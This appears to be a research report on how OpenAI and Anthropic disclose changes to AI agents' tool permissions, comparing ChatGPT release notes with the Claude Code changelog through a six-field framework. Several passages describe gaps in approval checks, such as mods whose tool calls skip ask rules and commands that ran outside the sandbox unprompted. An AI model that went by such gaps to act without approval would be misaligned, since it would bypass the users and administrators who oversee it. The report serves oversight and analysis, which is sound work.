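# What AI release notes and system cards disclose about new tool permissions

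## What a tool permission is and where changes are announced

A language model by itself only produces output, mostly text. AI assistants and agents, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are software products that also give the model tools, which are functions for reading or changing something outside the conversation, such as a mailbox, file or web page. A tool permission determines what the product may do with a tool, on whose behalf and with whose approval. Developers revise these permissions often, sometimes several times a week. They may announce a revision in release notes, on a help page or in a message to administrators, or they may not announce it at all. Users need this information to decide what to connect, administrators need it to decide what to allow, and outside researchers need it to judge what the product could do if something went wrong.

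### How a model comes to act

In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, the basic fact takes one sentence: "The model never runs anything on its own." The model produces a structured request, and other software carries it out:

1. The product sends the model the user's message together with a list of tools. Each entry gives a name, a description and the inputs that the tool accepts. Some tools may come from outside servers, through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).
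2. The model returns a request that names a tool and fills in its inputs.
3. The surrounding software checks the request against an approval rule. The action runs at once, waits for a person, goes to an automated check, or fails.
4. If the request passes, the software runs the tool and hands the result back to the model.
5. The model writes its reply or requests another tool, and the cycle repeats.

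OpenAI documents the same flow for its own models. When asked about the weather in Paris, the model outputs a call to a weather function with "Paris" as the input. The developer's application looks up the temperature and returns it to the model, which then writes the reply to the user.

The third step can involve several checks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and Anthropic describes six checks for developers who build on it. When the model requests a command, such as one that runs a project's tests, hooks (scripts the developer has installed) run first and can block it. Deny rules come next, and a match blocks the command even if a hook approved it. A matching ask rule sends the request out for confirmation. The permission mode, a setting for the whole session, is checked fourth. One mode approves file edits inside the working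 folder, and another approves nearly everything that reaches this check. Allow rules follow, and a match lets the command run. Any request still undecided goes to a function in the developer's application, which can ask a person.

Because of this order, if a developer adds a tool to the allow list, calls to it generally no longer reach that last function, and any safety check the developer wrote there stops applying to the tool. A deny rule against a whole tool acts even earlier, by removing the tool from the list the model receives, so the model doesn't have it available to request. Written instructions only affect what the model attempts, because Claude Code controls what runs.

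OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls on its coding agent, Codex. A sandbox limits the files and network addresses that commands can reach, and an approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. Changing either one changes what Codex can do unattended.

### Why one model has different permissions in different products

Permissions belong to the product, because the tool list and the approval rule sit outside the model. Claude's permissions therefore differ between products. In the chat app, the owner of an organization's account can set each tool of a connected app, such as Gmail or Slack, to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and members cannot override a restriction. Claude Code uses the rules and modes described above. Through the API, which other companies use to build on the model, the developer usually supplies the tools, runs them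 and chooses the approval rule. Web search and a few other tools run on Anthropic's servers instead, and have normally finished before the developer's application receives a response, so the developer's main decision is whether to switch them on.

Permissions can differ just as widely within one product. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026 by setting permissions and observing the agents' behaviour. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required the user's approval for every action that a permission setting covered. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail freely. They could not inspect the companies' code, so their comparison relies on observed behaviour, but that is enough to show that the name of a model, or even of an app, does not identify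 a set of permissions.

### Six fields

Computer security has a standard way to describe a request for access. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), for example, describes a request in four parts: who is asking, the action, the resource and the surrounding circumstances. A policy then allows or denies the request. AI products need a more detailed description, with six fields, because an action may begin without anyone asking for it and because there are several levels of "allow".

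The *resource* is what the tool can access, such as one folder, one mailbox, or every site on the web. By default, Codex on a programmer's own machine can write only to the active workspace, normally the current folder and some temporary ones.

The *operation* is what happens to the resource. The main division is between reading and writing, though writing includes acts as different as saving a draft and deleting a record.

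*Authority used* means the account or credential used for the action. Claude's connected apps usually have the permissions of the person using them, but a custom connection with a shared credential can access whatever that credential allows. Both arrangements can coexist in the workplace chat service Slack, where Anthropic allows Claude to use a person's own connected apps, after asking, or apps that an administrator has attached to the channel.

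The *trigger* is the user's request, schedule or event that starts the action. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information and found six business platforms whose agents can start work in response to an event such as a new email, with no human involvement during the task. Triggers also affect whether actions need approval. On HubSpot's Breeze platform, actions need approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it.

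The *approval rule*, the third step in the cycle above, does not always work as its label suggests. With "Needs approval" selected, Michael and Roesner saw Claude create an email draft without asking. The request carried a tag marking approval as unnecessary, and they found no way to turn this behaviour off except by revoking the tool. Some rules also leave room for judgement by design. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, confirmation depends on the app's permissions and the context of the action.

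A *default* is the setting that applies when someone hasn't chosen one. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, file transfers through connected apps are off until an owner enables them, but personal connected apps in Slack channels are on from the start for every Team organization. In Claude Code, Anthropic also uses "default" as the configuration value for the mode it otherwise calls Manual, even if a new session starts in a different mode.

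Several layers of permission may govern one action, and the strictest applies. For example, an email provider may allow ChatGPT to send messages while an administrator does not. OpenAI states that, for apps with this administrator control, the provider's approval does not automatically make new actions available in ChatGPT. The six fields therefore describe the combined result of these layers.

They also come close to what people weigh in practice. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Decisions about permission requests depended on the scope and risk of the action, the environment, familiarity with the agent, and whether the action fitted the task. An announcement can't establish in advance whether an action fits the task, because that depends on what the user wants done.

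### What counts as a change

A permission change is any difference in the six fields between two dates. To say whether it is an expansion takes a little notation. Let an action *a* be one combination of resource, operation, authority and trigger. Let *r(a)* be the strictness of its approval rule:

- 3: the software refuses it
- 2: a person must approve it
- 1: an automated check decides
- 0: it runs at once

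An action *a* is permitted if its restriction level, *r(a)*, is below 3. An update is an expansion if it permits an action that wasn't permitted before, or if it lowers the level of an action that was already permitted. It is a narrowing if it raises the level of any action. The same update can be both an expansion and a narrowing.

Researchers already compare ordinary access policies this way. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) covers the requests that each of two policies allows and the other does not. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, offers customers an automated check for whether an updated policy allows new access. These comparisons need only two answers, allow and deny. The four-point scale adds the case in which an action was already possible but a person is no longer involved in deciding whether to take it.

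Ranking a person above an automated check orders rules by how much say people have rather than by how much harm the rules prevent. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of those that overstepped the agent's remit.

The comparison also has to specify whose settings it covers. A new option that permits more expands permissions only for users who select it, while a new default applies to everyone who has never opened the settings page.

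The kinds of change that recur are these, each with an invented example:

- New tool: a writing assistant gains the ability to search the web.
- Read to write: an email assistant that could summarize messages can now send them.
- Wider resource: a coding agent that worked in one folder can now open the whole disk.
- New trigger: a report that the assistant prepared on request now runs every Monday.
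- Weaker approval: a shopping assistant stops asking before purchases under $20.
- Changed default: access to past files, once off until the user enabled it, is now on.
- Narrowing: an assistant that could delete records can now only archive them.

Real updates tend to mix them. Consider an invented calendar assistant before and after a single release:

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | The user's own calendar | The user's own calendar and those that colleagues share, except events marked private |
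| Operation | Read and create events | Read, create, move and cancel events |
| Authority used | The user's account | The user's account |
| Trigger | A request in the chat | A request in the chat, or a new email that proposes a meeting |
| Approval rule | Reading runs at once; creating waits for the user | Reading runs at once; an automated check judges every change |
| Default | Off until the user connects a calendar | All of the above is on for anyone who has already connected one |

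Moving and cancelling events are new actions, so *r* falls from 3 to 1. Creating an event on request was already possible, but an automated check now decides in place of the user, so the value falls from 2 to 1. The value for reading private events rises from 0 to 3. Authority has not changed, although the same account now reaches more calendars. The most consequential change, visible only when the rows are combined, is that anyone who can email the user may now be able to trigger a cancellation in a colleague's calendar without the user seeing it first.

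Even the person who makes such a change can miss its effects. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues, 2025) compares which requests succeeded before and after changes to published website software. In one case, an administrator had added database files and a rule to block public access to them. The rule covered names ending in ".sql" but missed a compressed copy ending in ".sql.gz", which left account data open to anyone. An accurate description of the edit would have mentioned a new restriction, but the list of newly successful requests showed the exposure.

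### Where developers announce changes

Release notes are dated lists of product changes for users or administrators. Companies add an entry after a launch or a visible change to the product. Changelogs are mainly for developers, and companies usually update them with each new software version, so they can include small changes that few users would notice.

Documentation tells people setting up or using a product how it works now. The developer edits it as the product changes, so it is a poor record of how the product used to work. For example, Michael and Roesner found no way in ChatGPT's chat mode to grant approval in advance. A later version of OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", with availability depending on the account and the app. Readers cannot tell from that page whether OpenAI added the settings in the meantime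 or the researchers' accounts lacked them.

Administrator notices go to the people who run a product for an organization, usually because a change requires them to make a decision. System cards are reports that developers publish with a model or product, covering its capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards, for readers including researchers, policymakers and business customers. However, Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific cards for only four of the 30 agents they studied. Security advisories are for administrators and security staff. They follow the discovery of a flaw and describe it, the affected versions, its severity and the remedy. A developer that widened a permission on purpose would ordinarily not issue one.

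We test each channel by whether a reader could use it alone to fill in the six fields before and after the change. If the text omits a field, we leave it blank, because the omission could mean either that nothing changed or that nobody mentioned the change. We also leave a field blank if the text only links to another page for it, though the link helps the reader.

OpenAI's administrator notice *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps* shows how the test works. The notice, published a day after the rollout, announced that four connected apps had gained new actions, "including write capabilities where supported". OpenAI advised administrators to review the apps' scopes (the access each app requests from the outside service) and referred them to separate help pages for details. An administrator who read only the notice would learn which services had changed and that some could now write,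 but not which write actions were added or which of the four apps had them.

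## Release notes for chat assistants

OpenAI publishes separate release notes for different ChatGPT customers. *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) is mainly for people with personal accounts, *ChatGPT Business* (2026) is for teams on the Business plan, and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) is for larger organizations and universities. Many changes appear on more than one page in different words, so comparing the pages shows which permission fields each audience gets and when one audience would need to read another's page. The comparison covers only OpenAI, so it can't show whether OpenAI discloses more or less than other developers.

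### Dots

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, agents in ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. The consumer page lists that day's 16 entries alphabetically, so "Meet your dot" appears between a model upgrade and a tool that takes meeting notes.

According to the entry, a dot can use the apps its owner connects and has its own cloud computer. The owner sets a goal and defines what the dot may do on its own, and the dot can bring results back for review. OpenAI did not list the permitted operations, so it is unclear whether a dot may send an email or only draft one. OpenAI also did not identify the accounts a dot uses on its cloud computer or state which approval rule applies before the owner defines what the dot may do on its own.

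Some of this was public elsewhere. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that same day that dots have a browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, work through Slack and Microsoft Teams, and ask for approval before sensitive actions. Anyone relying on the release notes would have had to follow a link to learn this.

The consumer entry also includes a notice to Enterprise customers that their access is a beta and is off by default. The Enterprise page has eight entries for 29 September and more over the next four weeks, but as of 26 October none was about dots. An administrator who followed only that page would not have known there was an agent to switch on. OpenAI may have written to beta customers directly, and the default setting limits the harm from a missed announcement.

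Also on 29 September, OpenAI's consumer notes introduced a related change, automations that start when something changes in a connected app. Apps that support the feature send the event through MCP, and ChatGPT then follows the user's instructions, for example by preparing a summary when new information arrives in a channel. The entry specifies that the connected account must have access to the event and to any information the task uses. It does not cover which apps qualify, whether an automation may write as well as read, or when it must wait for approval. The closest Enterprise entry that day was for "team tasks", recurring work that colleagues share, which can run on a schedule or a "supported trigger", but the entry did not list the triggers.

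Two earlier changes that reached Enterprise customers were announced only in the consumer notes. On 8 June, in a list that began with interactive charts, OpenAI announced that people with Gmail or Outlook connected could have ChatGPT draft an email and then choose to send it from the chat. The entry names Business and Enterprise among the eligible plans, but neither plan's own page has an entry for it. On 17 June, OpenAI introduced scheduled tasks that can check connected apps for changes, again naming both plans. The only entry on the Enterprise page for that day is about data exports for universities.

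OpenAI kept changing dots after launch. On 28 October it began letting Pro subscribers in the United States text their dots, and the dots could text them first. According to the release note, a dot can exchange texts only with its owner, and texting does not give it access to the owner's other text conversations. OpenAI did not specify whether an owner could approve an action by text.

A separate page, OpenAI's *release notes* (2026), describes payments more fully. The Wallet feature lets a dot pay for purchases. Before each payment, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then approves with biometrics such as Face ID. The dot pays with a substitute credential and never receives the real card details. On 2 December, Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI was extending dots to the cheaper Plus plan and Wallet to Plus subscribers in the United States. Dots could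 also now sign in to websites through a password manager. Within about nine weeks, dots had gained texting, payments and website sign-in, none of which appeared in the launch entry.

### One change in two versions

On 25 August 2026, OpenAI announced in both its consumer and Enterprise release notes that tasks in ChatGPT Work could now start from a webhook, an automatic message that one service sends another when something happens. ChatGPT Work is an agent for longer tasks that can use connected apps and files. A user can ask it to respond when a Gmail message arrives, when someone posts in a Slack channel, or when a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) is updated.

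In the consumer version, OpenAI explained that actions requiring approval pause until the user reviews them. The Enterprise version omits this sentence. There, OpenAI told administrators that the feature was off by default, which setting controls it and where to find that setting. It also warned healthcare customers not to use these tasks for protected health information.

An administrator deciding whether to turn the feature on would want to know which actions require a pause for approval, and the two versions together don't identify them. OpenAI's examples involve summarizing a message or drafting next steps, but neither version limits tasks to that kind of work.

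The entries are clearer about whose access a task uses. People can share a task, but each recipient connects their own apps and runs an independent copy, which does not use the original author's account.

Neither version covers what happens when a stranger's message starts the task, as in the invented calendar example. If the task responds to every new email, an outsider controls when it runs and supplies some of the text the model reads. Pausing before an action would reduce the risk only for actions on the unpublished list.

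On the same day, OpenAI announced in the consumer notes that Work could also complete tasks on some websites where the user has an account. OpenAI was more specific about approval here, promising that ChatGPT would always ask before consequential actions such as completing a reservation or payment. The user signs in and the model never sees the password, but the session may stay open, so ChatGPT could act through the user's account in a later task without a new login.

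### From reading to writing

Several of the largest expansions in 2026 let ChatGPT change information in apps it could previously only search. OpenAI told enterprise administrators about one of these expansions in two steps. It first announced, on 11 March, that its apps for Outlook email, Outlook calendars, SharePoint and Teams would request wider scopes. Administrators of Entra, Microsoft's service for managing accounts and access, had to approve the new scopes before new users connected. OpenAI said that approval would not add any new actions to ChatGPT.

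Write actions followed on 13 March, when ChatGPT became able to draft Outlook emails, create Google documents and spreadsheets, and set up meetings. They stayed off until an administrator enabled them for each app. The two entries make clear how Microsoft's permission layer and OpenAI's fit together. However, OpenAI gave examples of the operations rather than a complete list, and did not state in either entry whether ChatGPT would ask the user before each write.

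The consumer notes have no entry for these write actions, so consumers can't tell from the notes whether personal accounts already had them or did not receive them at that time.

On 8 April OpenAI was much more specific about shared Outlook mailboxes and calendars. In a shared mailbox, ChatGPT could:

- read messages and browse folders
- mark messages read or unread, and move them
- send plain-text email from the mailbox or on its behalf

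For shared calendars, the entry covers creating, updating, responding to, cancelling and deleting events, as well as attaching small files. An administrator could check each operation against the organization's policy. OpenAI advised administrators to review the app's controls before enabling the additions. But the entry again omits the approval rule, even though cancelling a meeting on a shared calendar immediately affects other people.

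The Slack entry of 19 June falls between these two in detail. ChatGPT could already search Slack, and administrators could now also let it join channels, set reminders, upload files and edit a person's profile, among other actions. Some actions might need new scopes or approval from a Slack administrator. If nobody approved the scopes, existing features that didn't need them would keep working, so an administrator could refuse the expansion without losing search.

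Changes to whose authority an app uses are rarer in the notes and harder to spot. On 30 April, OpenAI announced that a version of its SharePoint app, which copies an organization's files into a searchable index, would move from "delegated" to "application" scopes. Delegated scopes let an app act on behalf of a signed-in person, while application scopes give it access of its own. OpenAI explained that syncing would no longer depend only on the files visible to the administrator who had set it up. The app was still reading files from SharePoint, so a notice confined to new features could easily have omitted the change. An Entra administrator had to approve the new scopes before they took effect.

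### Different defaults for the same release

The same update could be on by default for one kind of customer and off by default for another. The release notes disclose this clearly, but readers need to check more than one page to see it.

| Change in 2026 | Consumer notes | Business notes | Enterprise and Edu notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Google Drive actions, 25 March | Available to people who connect or reconnect the app | On | Off |
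| Updated Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox apps, 27 March | Existing users reconnect to get them | Apps enabled automatically | Off |
| Workspace agents, which teams build for repeated tasks, 22 April | No entry | On | Off (Enterprise) |
| Sites, which lets users build and host web apps, 2 June | No entry that day | On | Off |

The first row is a reversal for Business customers. On 13 March OpenAI had told Business and Enterprise customers that write actions in Google and Microsoft apps would stay off until an administrator enabled them. Twelve days later the new Google Drive actions were on by default for Business customers, and the entry does not specify whether any of these actions could write. Administrators therefore could not rely on the earlier entry as a general rule.

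On 20 April, OpenAI gave Business administrators a setting for actions added to an app later. They can enable all new actions, enable only those that read, or keep new actions off until someone reviews them. If an organization enables them all, new actions take effect without a further decision from its administrator. Release notes matter more in that case, because they may be the only thing that prompts the administrator to check what changed.

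### Access that arrives switched on

OpenAI told Enterprise and Edu administrators in advance that two defaults would change unless they intervened. The larger change was ChatGPT Work, which the 9 July entry described as an agent that could work across connected apps and files, and run tasks once, on a schedule or in response to a trigger. On the web and on phones, it would be off for a two-week preview, then turn on automatically unless an administrator opted out.

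On 23 July, OpenAI confirmed that Work was now on for members by default. The confirmation, placed between entries on voice features and default models, doesn't repeat what Work can do. An administrator who missed the first notice would need to find it to learn how much access came with the change. The July description covers approval only with a general statement that users can approve "important actions".

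OpenAI announced in a single entry on 17 September that ChatGPT could draft, summarize, revise and format documents from a sidebar in Microsoft Word, and that access would be on by default from 1 October. Administrators could turn it off in ChatGPT. A Microsoft 365 administrator also had to allow the add-in, so the new default alone did not give every employee access. The consumer entry for Word has no default-on date because each person installs the add-in themselves.

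Both notices allowed about two weeks for a decision. That is more useful than an announcement on the day of the change, but only if an administrator checks the page in time. Neither new default required a member or administrator to approve anything in ChatGPT.

### "Existing permissions still apply"

Many entries end with an assurance that existing permissions still apply. This usually means that a new feature won't give an account access to files it couldn't already open, or won't override an administrator's restriction. For example, when OpenAI added Box, Dropbox and SharePoint to ChatGPT's file library on 10 September, it specified that existing file permissions and workspace controls applied.

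The word "permissions" could refer to the provider's, the employer's or the user's settings. OpenAI separates these on its help page about app permissions. The app settings determine when ChatGPT may read or act, but they don't grant access at the provider or override a workspace's policy. When a release note mentions only "existing permissions", readers can't tell which of these it covers.

On 23 September, OpenAI allowed ChatGPT Voice to use connected apps and described the change in two entries. It told consumers that existing connections, permissions and usage limits applied. It also told enterprise administrators that enabling Voice would not enable Work or a blocked app, and that users would review on screen any action needing approval. The longer entry is more helpful because readers can learn from it whether a spoken "yes" would be enough to approve an action.

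Even a precise assurance can be true of an update that expands what an assistant may do. Suppose someone connected Gmail to ChatGPT in July to ask questions about their mail, then set up a webhook task in September. ChatGPT uses the same account with the same Gmail access, but an incoming message can now start work that previously needed a request or a schedule. In the notation introduced earlier, the trigger is part of the action *a*, so this is a newly permitted action even if every existing permission is unchanged.

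On 31 August, OpenAI let Work and Codex discover and use the tools that websites offer to AI agents, without a separate connection, in the desktop app's built-in browser. It said existing website-access rules and confirmations for sensitive actions still applied. But people who had allowed ChatGPT to use a website before August did so when it could not call the site's own tools.

Readers also need to know their current settings for the assurance to be useful. On 18 June, OpenAI announced in the consumer notes that users could choose when ChatGPT asks before using connected apps, but it did not name the default. It named a default, "Allow low-risk actions", in those notes on 14 September, in an entry about health data. Enterprise administrators had known since 8 June that their own default was called "Important actions".

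Release notes are easier to use when they state limits directly. On 15 May, OpenAI let Pro users connect their financial accounts and specified that ChatGPT could not move money, pay bills, place trades or file taxes. Readers could understand these limits without knowing their existing settings.

In mid-2025, a Google announcement caused alarm by conflating two controls. Google emailed Android users that its assistant, Gemini, would soon be able to help them use Phone, Messages and WhatsApp whether a setting called Gemini Apps Activity was on or off. That setting determines whether Google saves people's chats with Gemini and may use them to improve its AI. Turning it off had also kept Gemini from working with those apps, so some people reasonably treated it as the switch for access.

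Many recipients took the email to mean that Gemini would read their messages regardless of their choices. Google responded that the change let people place calls and send messages through Gemini without turning on activity saving, and that they could still disconnect the apps in a different setting. For people who had turned activity saving off, the change still expanded Gemini's permissions by default. The email named the apps but did not clearly distinguish sending messages from reading them, and people were worried about Gemini reading theirs.

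### Removals and status pages

OpenAI can be very specific when it removes access. On 10 August it told Enterprise and Edu administrators that members could no longer set up their own synced connections, which copy content from an outside service for ChatGPT to search. Four days later it would disable existing connections and begin deleting the copied data. The entry lists 12 services in a table, with the action required for each or a statement that a replacement was pending. None of the write-action entries has anything comparable. This may be because customers notice when something stops working, and OpenAI has to tell them what to do instead.

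Companies may report an unplanned removal on a status page rather than in release notes. OpenAI used its status page to report an undated incident in which write actions for some workspace connectors had switched off automatically. Administrators could re-enable the actions manually while engineers worked on a fix, and OpenAI later marked the incident as resolved.

By the definition used here, that was a narrowing followed by an expansion. The status report gives the affected operation and a remedy, but not the connectors, the number of workspaces or the cause. It also does not specify whether OpenAI restored each administrator's earlier choices exactly. The Enterprise notes from October 2025 to October 2026 have no matching entry, so an administrator trying to explain a gap in ChatGPT's activity would need to check the status page too.

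### How the entries fill the six fields

Few entries cover every field, but doing so takes little space. On 29 September, OpenAI let Enterprise members build private Sites, such as a dashboard of open issues, that draw on connected apps. In 72 words, it explained that visitors approve read-only access to their own accounts, that the organization must also approve, and that the setting is off by default. It also covered triggers, stating that access works while a visitor is using the site and that scheduled background tasks can't reuse it.

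The table compares that entry with ten others that changed what ChatGPT could do. These are prominent cases, not a random sample. All eleven include at least some information about the default, but six don't mention the approval rule. A dash marks a field that the entry doesn't specify.

| Product and notes | Resource | Operation | Authority used | Trigger | Approval rule | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
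| Dots, consumer | Connected apps; own cloud computer | — | — | Continues between conversations | Owner defines what it may do alone | Owner creates the dot; off for Enterprise |
| App-event automations, consumer | Supported apps | One example, a summary | Connected account | Change in a connected app | — | User sets up each one |
| Webhook tasks, consumer | Gmail, Slack, GitHub | Examples only | User's own connected apps | New message or pull request activity | Pauses where approval is required | User sets up each one |
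| Webhook tasks, Enterprise | Gmail, Slack, GitHub | Examples only | User's own connected apps | New message or pull request activity | — | Off |
| Google and Microsoft write actions, Enterprise | Email, documents, calendars | Examples only | — | — | — | Off |
| Outlook sharing, Enterprise | Shared mailboxes and calendars | Detailed list | User's Microsoft permissions | User's request | — | Administrator enables new actions |
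| Slack actions, Enterprise | Slack | Examples only | — | — | — | Administrator enables them |
| ChatGPT Work, Enterprise | Connected apps and files | General description | — | Request, schedule or trigger | User can approve "important actions" | Off for two weeks, then on |
| Word, Enterprise | Word documents | Draft, summarize, revise, format | — | — | — | On from 1 October |
| Connected apps in Sites, Enterprise | Supported apps | Read only | Visitor's own accounts | Visitor using the site | Visitor and organization approve access | Off |
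| Wallet for dots, separate notes | Saved payment card | Pay for purchases | Substitute credential for the user's card | — | User reviews, then approves with biometrics | User adds a card |

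## Changelogs and documentation for coding agents

OpenAI's release notes for ChatGPT usually describe each new feature briefly. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code is far more detailed, with separate lines for changes to the wording of an upgrade button and to when the agent must ask before acting. A permission change may be one line among a hundred, so readers have to search for it.

### How the Claude Code changelog works

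The changelog is a text file in Claude Code's public GitHub repository, and Anthropic (2026) generates a web page from it. Users can run `claude --version` to check which release they have.

Releases are sometimes almost daily. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists ten releases between 10 and 18 April, including one whose only line is about a progress hint. There were seven dated entries from 30 October to 10 November, and the one for 9 November had more than 100 lines.

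In April each entry was a plain list. By November, Anthropic was grouping the items in longer entries by type, with new features under "Added" and altered behaviour under "Changed". Long lists of improvements and bug fixes are collapsed by default. Permissions have no group of their own, so a new restriction could appear as an addition, a change, an improvement or a fix.

A few of the April lines began with "Security:". The three on 17 April all described changes that narrowed permissions. One change, for example, meant that a rule allowing the file-search command `find` no longer let it delete files or run other programs without asking. But Anthropic did not use the prefix consistently. The same release fixed a flaw that had let some commands run outside the sandbox without a prompt, and that line has no prefix. None of the November lines has one either.

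Readers also can't use version numbers to check that the changelog is complete. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.252 to v2.1.258 Key Updates* (2026) notes that version numbers 2.1.253 to 2.1.256 are missing from both the changelog and npm, the public registry that distributes the software. Yet version 2.1.258 fixed a bug introduced in 2.1.255. A missing number could therefore mean either that a build never reached the public registry or that Anthropic skipped the number.

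### One release, line by line

The entry for 9 November, version 2.1.321, has three lines under "Added" and 26 under "Changed". Sorting them by their effect on permissions requires a rule:

- A line counts if its own wording describes a change in which tools the agent or its extensions have, or in any of the six permission fields.
- Expansion and narrowing are as defined earlier, and a line that does both is mixed.
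- A new setting counts only if the line makes clear which way it moves permissions.
- The choice of model doesn't count, and neither do programs that Claude Code starts for its own upkeep.

Several lines concern extensions. A plugin is an installable bundle of extensions, a marketplace is a catalogue of plugins, and a skill is a file of instructions that Claude can load. Anthropic calls a plugin a "mod" if it has code that responds to events inside Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs*, a mod can observe or rewrite tool calls, add its own tools, run tasks on a timer, and access files and the network. Users can install a mod, write one, or have Claude write one.

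Thirteen of the 29 lines change permissions under this rule. The first column of the table gives each line's place in the entry.

| Place | Change | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Mods that Claude writes turn on without asking in two permission modes and don't load in a third | Mixed | Removes a prompt in some sessions and blocks these mods in others |
| 8 | Tool calls made by mods raise no prompt | Expansion | Removes a person's approval |
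| 11 | Skills stored inside the user's plugin folder no longer load when Claude works on files there | Narrowing | Fewer skills available |
| 15 | A desktop session can send 20 messages to the user's other sessions before waiting for the user, up from 10 | Expansion | Ten more messages without a person |
| 16 | Claude Code denies an outside program's approval of a question if it sets an undocumented timeout | Narrowing | Refuses one form of approval |
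| 17 | Nobody can add a marketplace from another source under a name the organization has declared | Narrowing | Fewer sources of plugins |
| 18 | Browser tools supplied by another app follow the organization's browser policy | Narrowing | The policy can now block them |
| 19 | Some company gateways combine the MCP servers from every policy that matches a developer | Expansion | More tools available |
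| 21 | Non-interactive sessions reload mods when their files change | Expansion | Altered code can start running mid-session |
| 23 | In some cloud sessions, a script can't replace the user's answer to a question, or a plan, before Claude reads it | Narrowing | Protects what the user answered or approved |
| 24 | `/bin/cp` and `/bin/mv` get the same path checks as `cp` and `mv` | Narrowing | Closes a way around the checks |
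| 27 | A check on commands containing the user's email address refuses one kind and stops asking about the rest | Mixed | Some commands are blocked, others run unprompted |
| 28 | A connected phone or browser can't move a session to another folder | Narrowing | Fixes the folder at the start |

That makes four expansions, seven narrowings and two mixed lines. The other 16 are unrelated to permissions. They cover:

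- the new Claude Fable 5.2 model and the transfer of saved model choices to it
- wording about subscription plans, fast mode and a safeguard message
- advice to Claude on charts and typefaces
- a sign-in warning, exit codes, activity logs, network addresses and shortened command text
- a settings file for remote sessions, the way Claude Code finds programs on Windows, and the storage of data from replaced plugins

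The total of 13 could reasonably be higher or lower. A broader rule might include the last three items, which affect security, bringing the total to 16. A stricter rule might exclude five lines that affect the agent only indirectly (11, 16, 17, 21 and 23), leaving eight. Either way, the entry mixes expansions with narrowings without labeling either.

### The line about mods

In the eighth and most consequential line, Anthropic says that mods' own tool calls now "raise no permission prompt, even under your own ask rules". For example, if a user has set an ask rule for publishing code, Claude Code no longer stops for confirmation when a mod publishes it.

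In the notation used earlier, *r* falls from 2 to 0, or to 1 if an automated check still applies, but the line doesn't specify whether one does. Deny rules and organization policy remain in force, so a user can forbid a mod's action altogether but can't choose to approve it case by case. The change also applies to unattended runs, where Claude Code would generally refuse an action that needed approval because nobody is there to give it.

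The change listed just before this one increases its effect. In auto mode, where an automated classifier reviews most actions, and in bypass mode, which skips most checks, Claude Code no longer asks before turning on a mod that Claude has written. Anthropic added that this holds even if an organization has restricted commands outside the sandbox or network addresses. In those modes, Claude can write a mod that then calls tools, without the user approving the mod or its calls. Only five days earlier, Anthropic had begun recording the user's answer when Claude Code asked whether to turn on such a mod.

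The two lines about mods come right after one changing "Upgrade to Max" to "Upgrade to Max or Ultra" and before two about saved model choices and the labels for fast mode. Neither gives a reason or a link to documentation. A reader would also need the documentation to learn that mods can run on a timer, so a tool call might happen without a user request.

Summaries can omit the change entirely. *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), on the release-note aggregator Releasebot, introduces this release with the new model and the settings file for remote sessions. It then mentions security, reliability and performance fixes, but not mods or prompts.

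Still, Anthropic's line is unusually exact about which safeguards stop applying and which remain. If it had instead said that existing permissions still apply, as ChatGPT's notes often do, readers would have had no reason to suspect that their ask rules no longer covered everything.

### What the count leaves out

The table covers only the lines that are visible when the page opens. Releasebot reproduces the folded part too, which contains more than 70 fixes. The first few include:

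- a read-only command that ran outside the sandbox without a prompt
- a permission check that judged a file write from the wrong folder and did not prompt
- deny rules that did not apply to files copied or moved into a directory

These fixes are narrowings under the definition used here, because Claude Code now stops actions that it previously allowed. Anthropic may regard them as restoring the intended rule, but someone deciding whether last month's settings were safe would want to know about them. At least one fix widens permissions, since certain file searches no longer trigger a prompt when the command contains a shorthand for the current folder. Counting only the visible lines therefore understates the number of permission changes, and probably the share that are narrowings.

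One release also isn't enough to establish how often Anthropic expands permissions. This report includes this release because of its line about mods, so its proportions may be unusual. The count gives that line the same weight as the one about `/bin/cp`, though their effects are very different. The count is also based on Anthropic's descriptions, not on tests of the software.

The mixture is not unusual, however. Six of the seven entries from 30 October to 10 November contain at least one line that changes permissions. The exception, on 10 November, has a single line about faster responses through Google's cloud.

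### Permissions that change several times in two weeks

Line 27 is hard to understand without the releases before and after it. On 3 November Anthropic added a check that made Claude Code ask the user before a web or shell tool call sent their account email address over the network. Six days later Anthropic limited the check to shell commands that contained the address and also specified a User-Agent, the label a program uses to identify itself to a website. Claude Code now refused those commands without asking.

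Version 2.1.325, which Releasebot first recorded on 14 November, then extended the refusal to scripts that a command runs, file writes, web fetches and MCP calls that use the email address as a program's identity. Someone who read only the first entry would think that Claude Code always asked before sending their address. They would have needed to read all three entries to learn the rule in force by mid-November.

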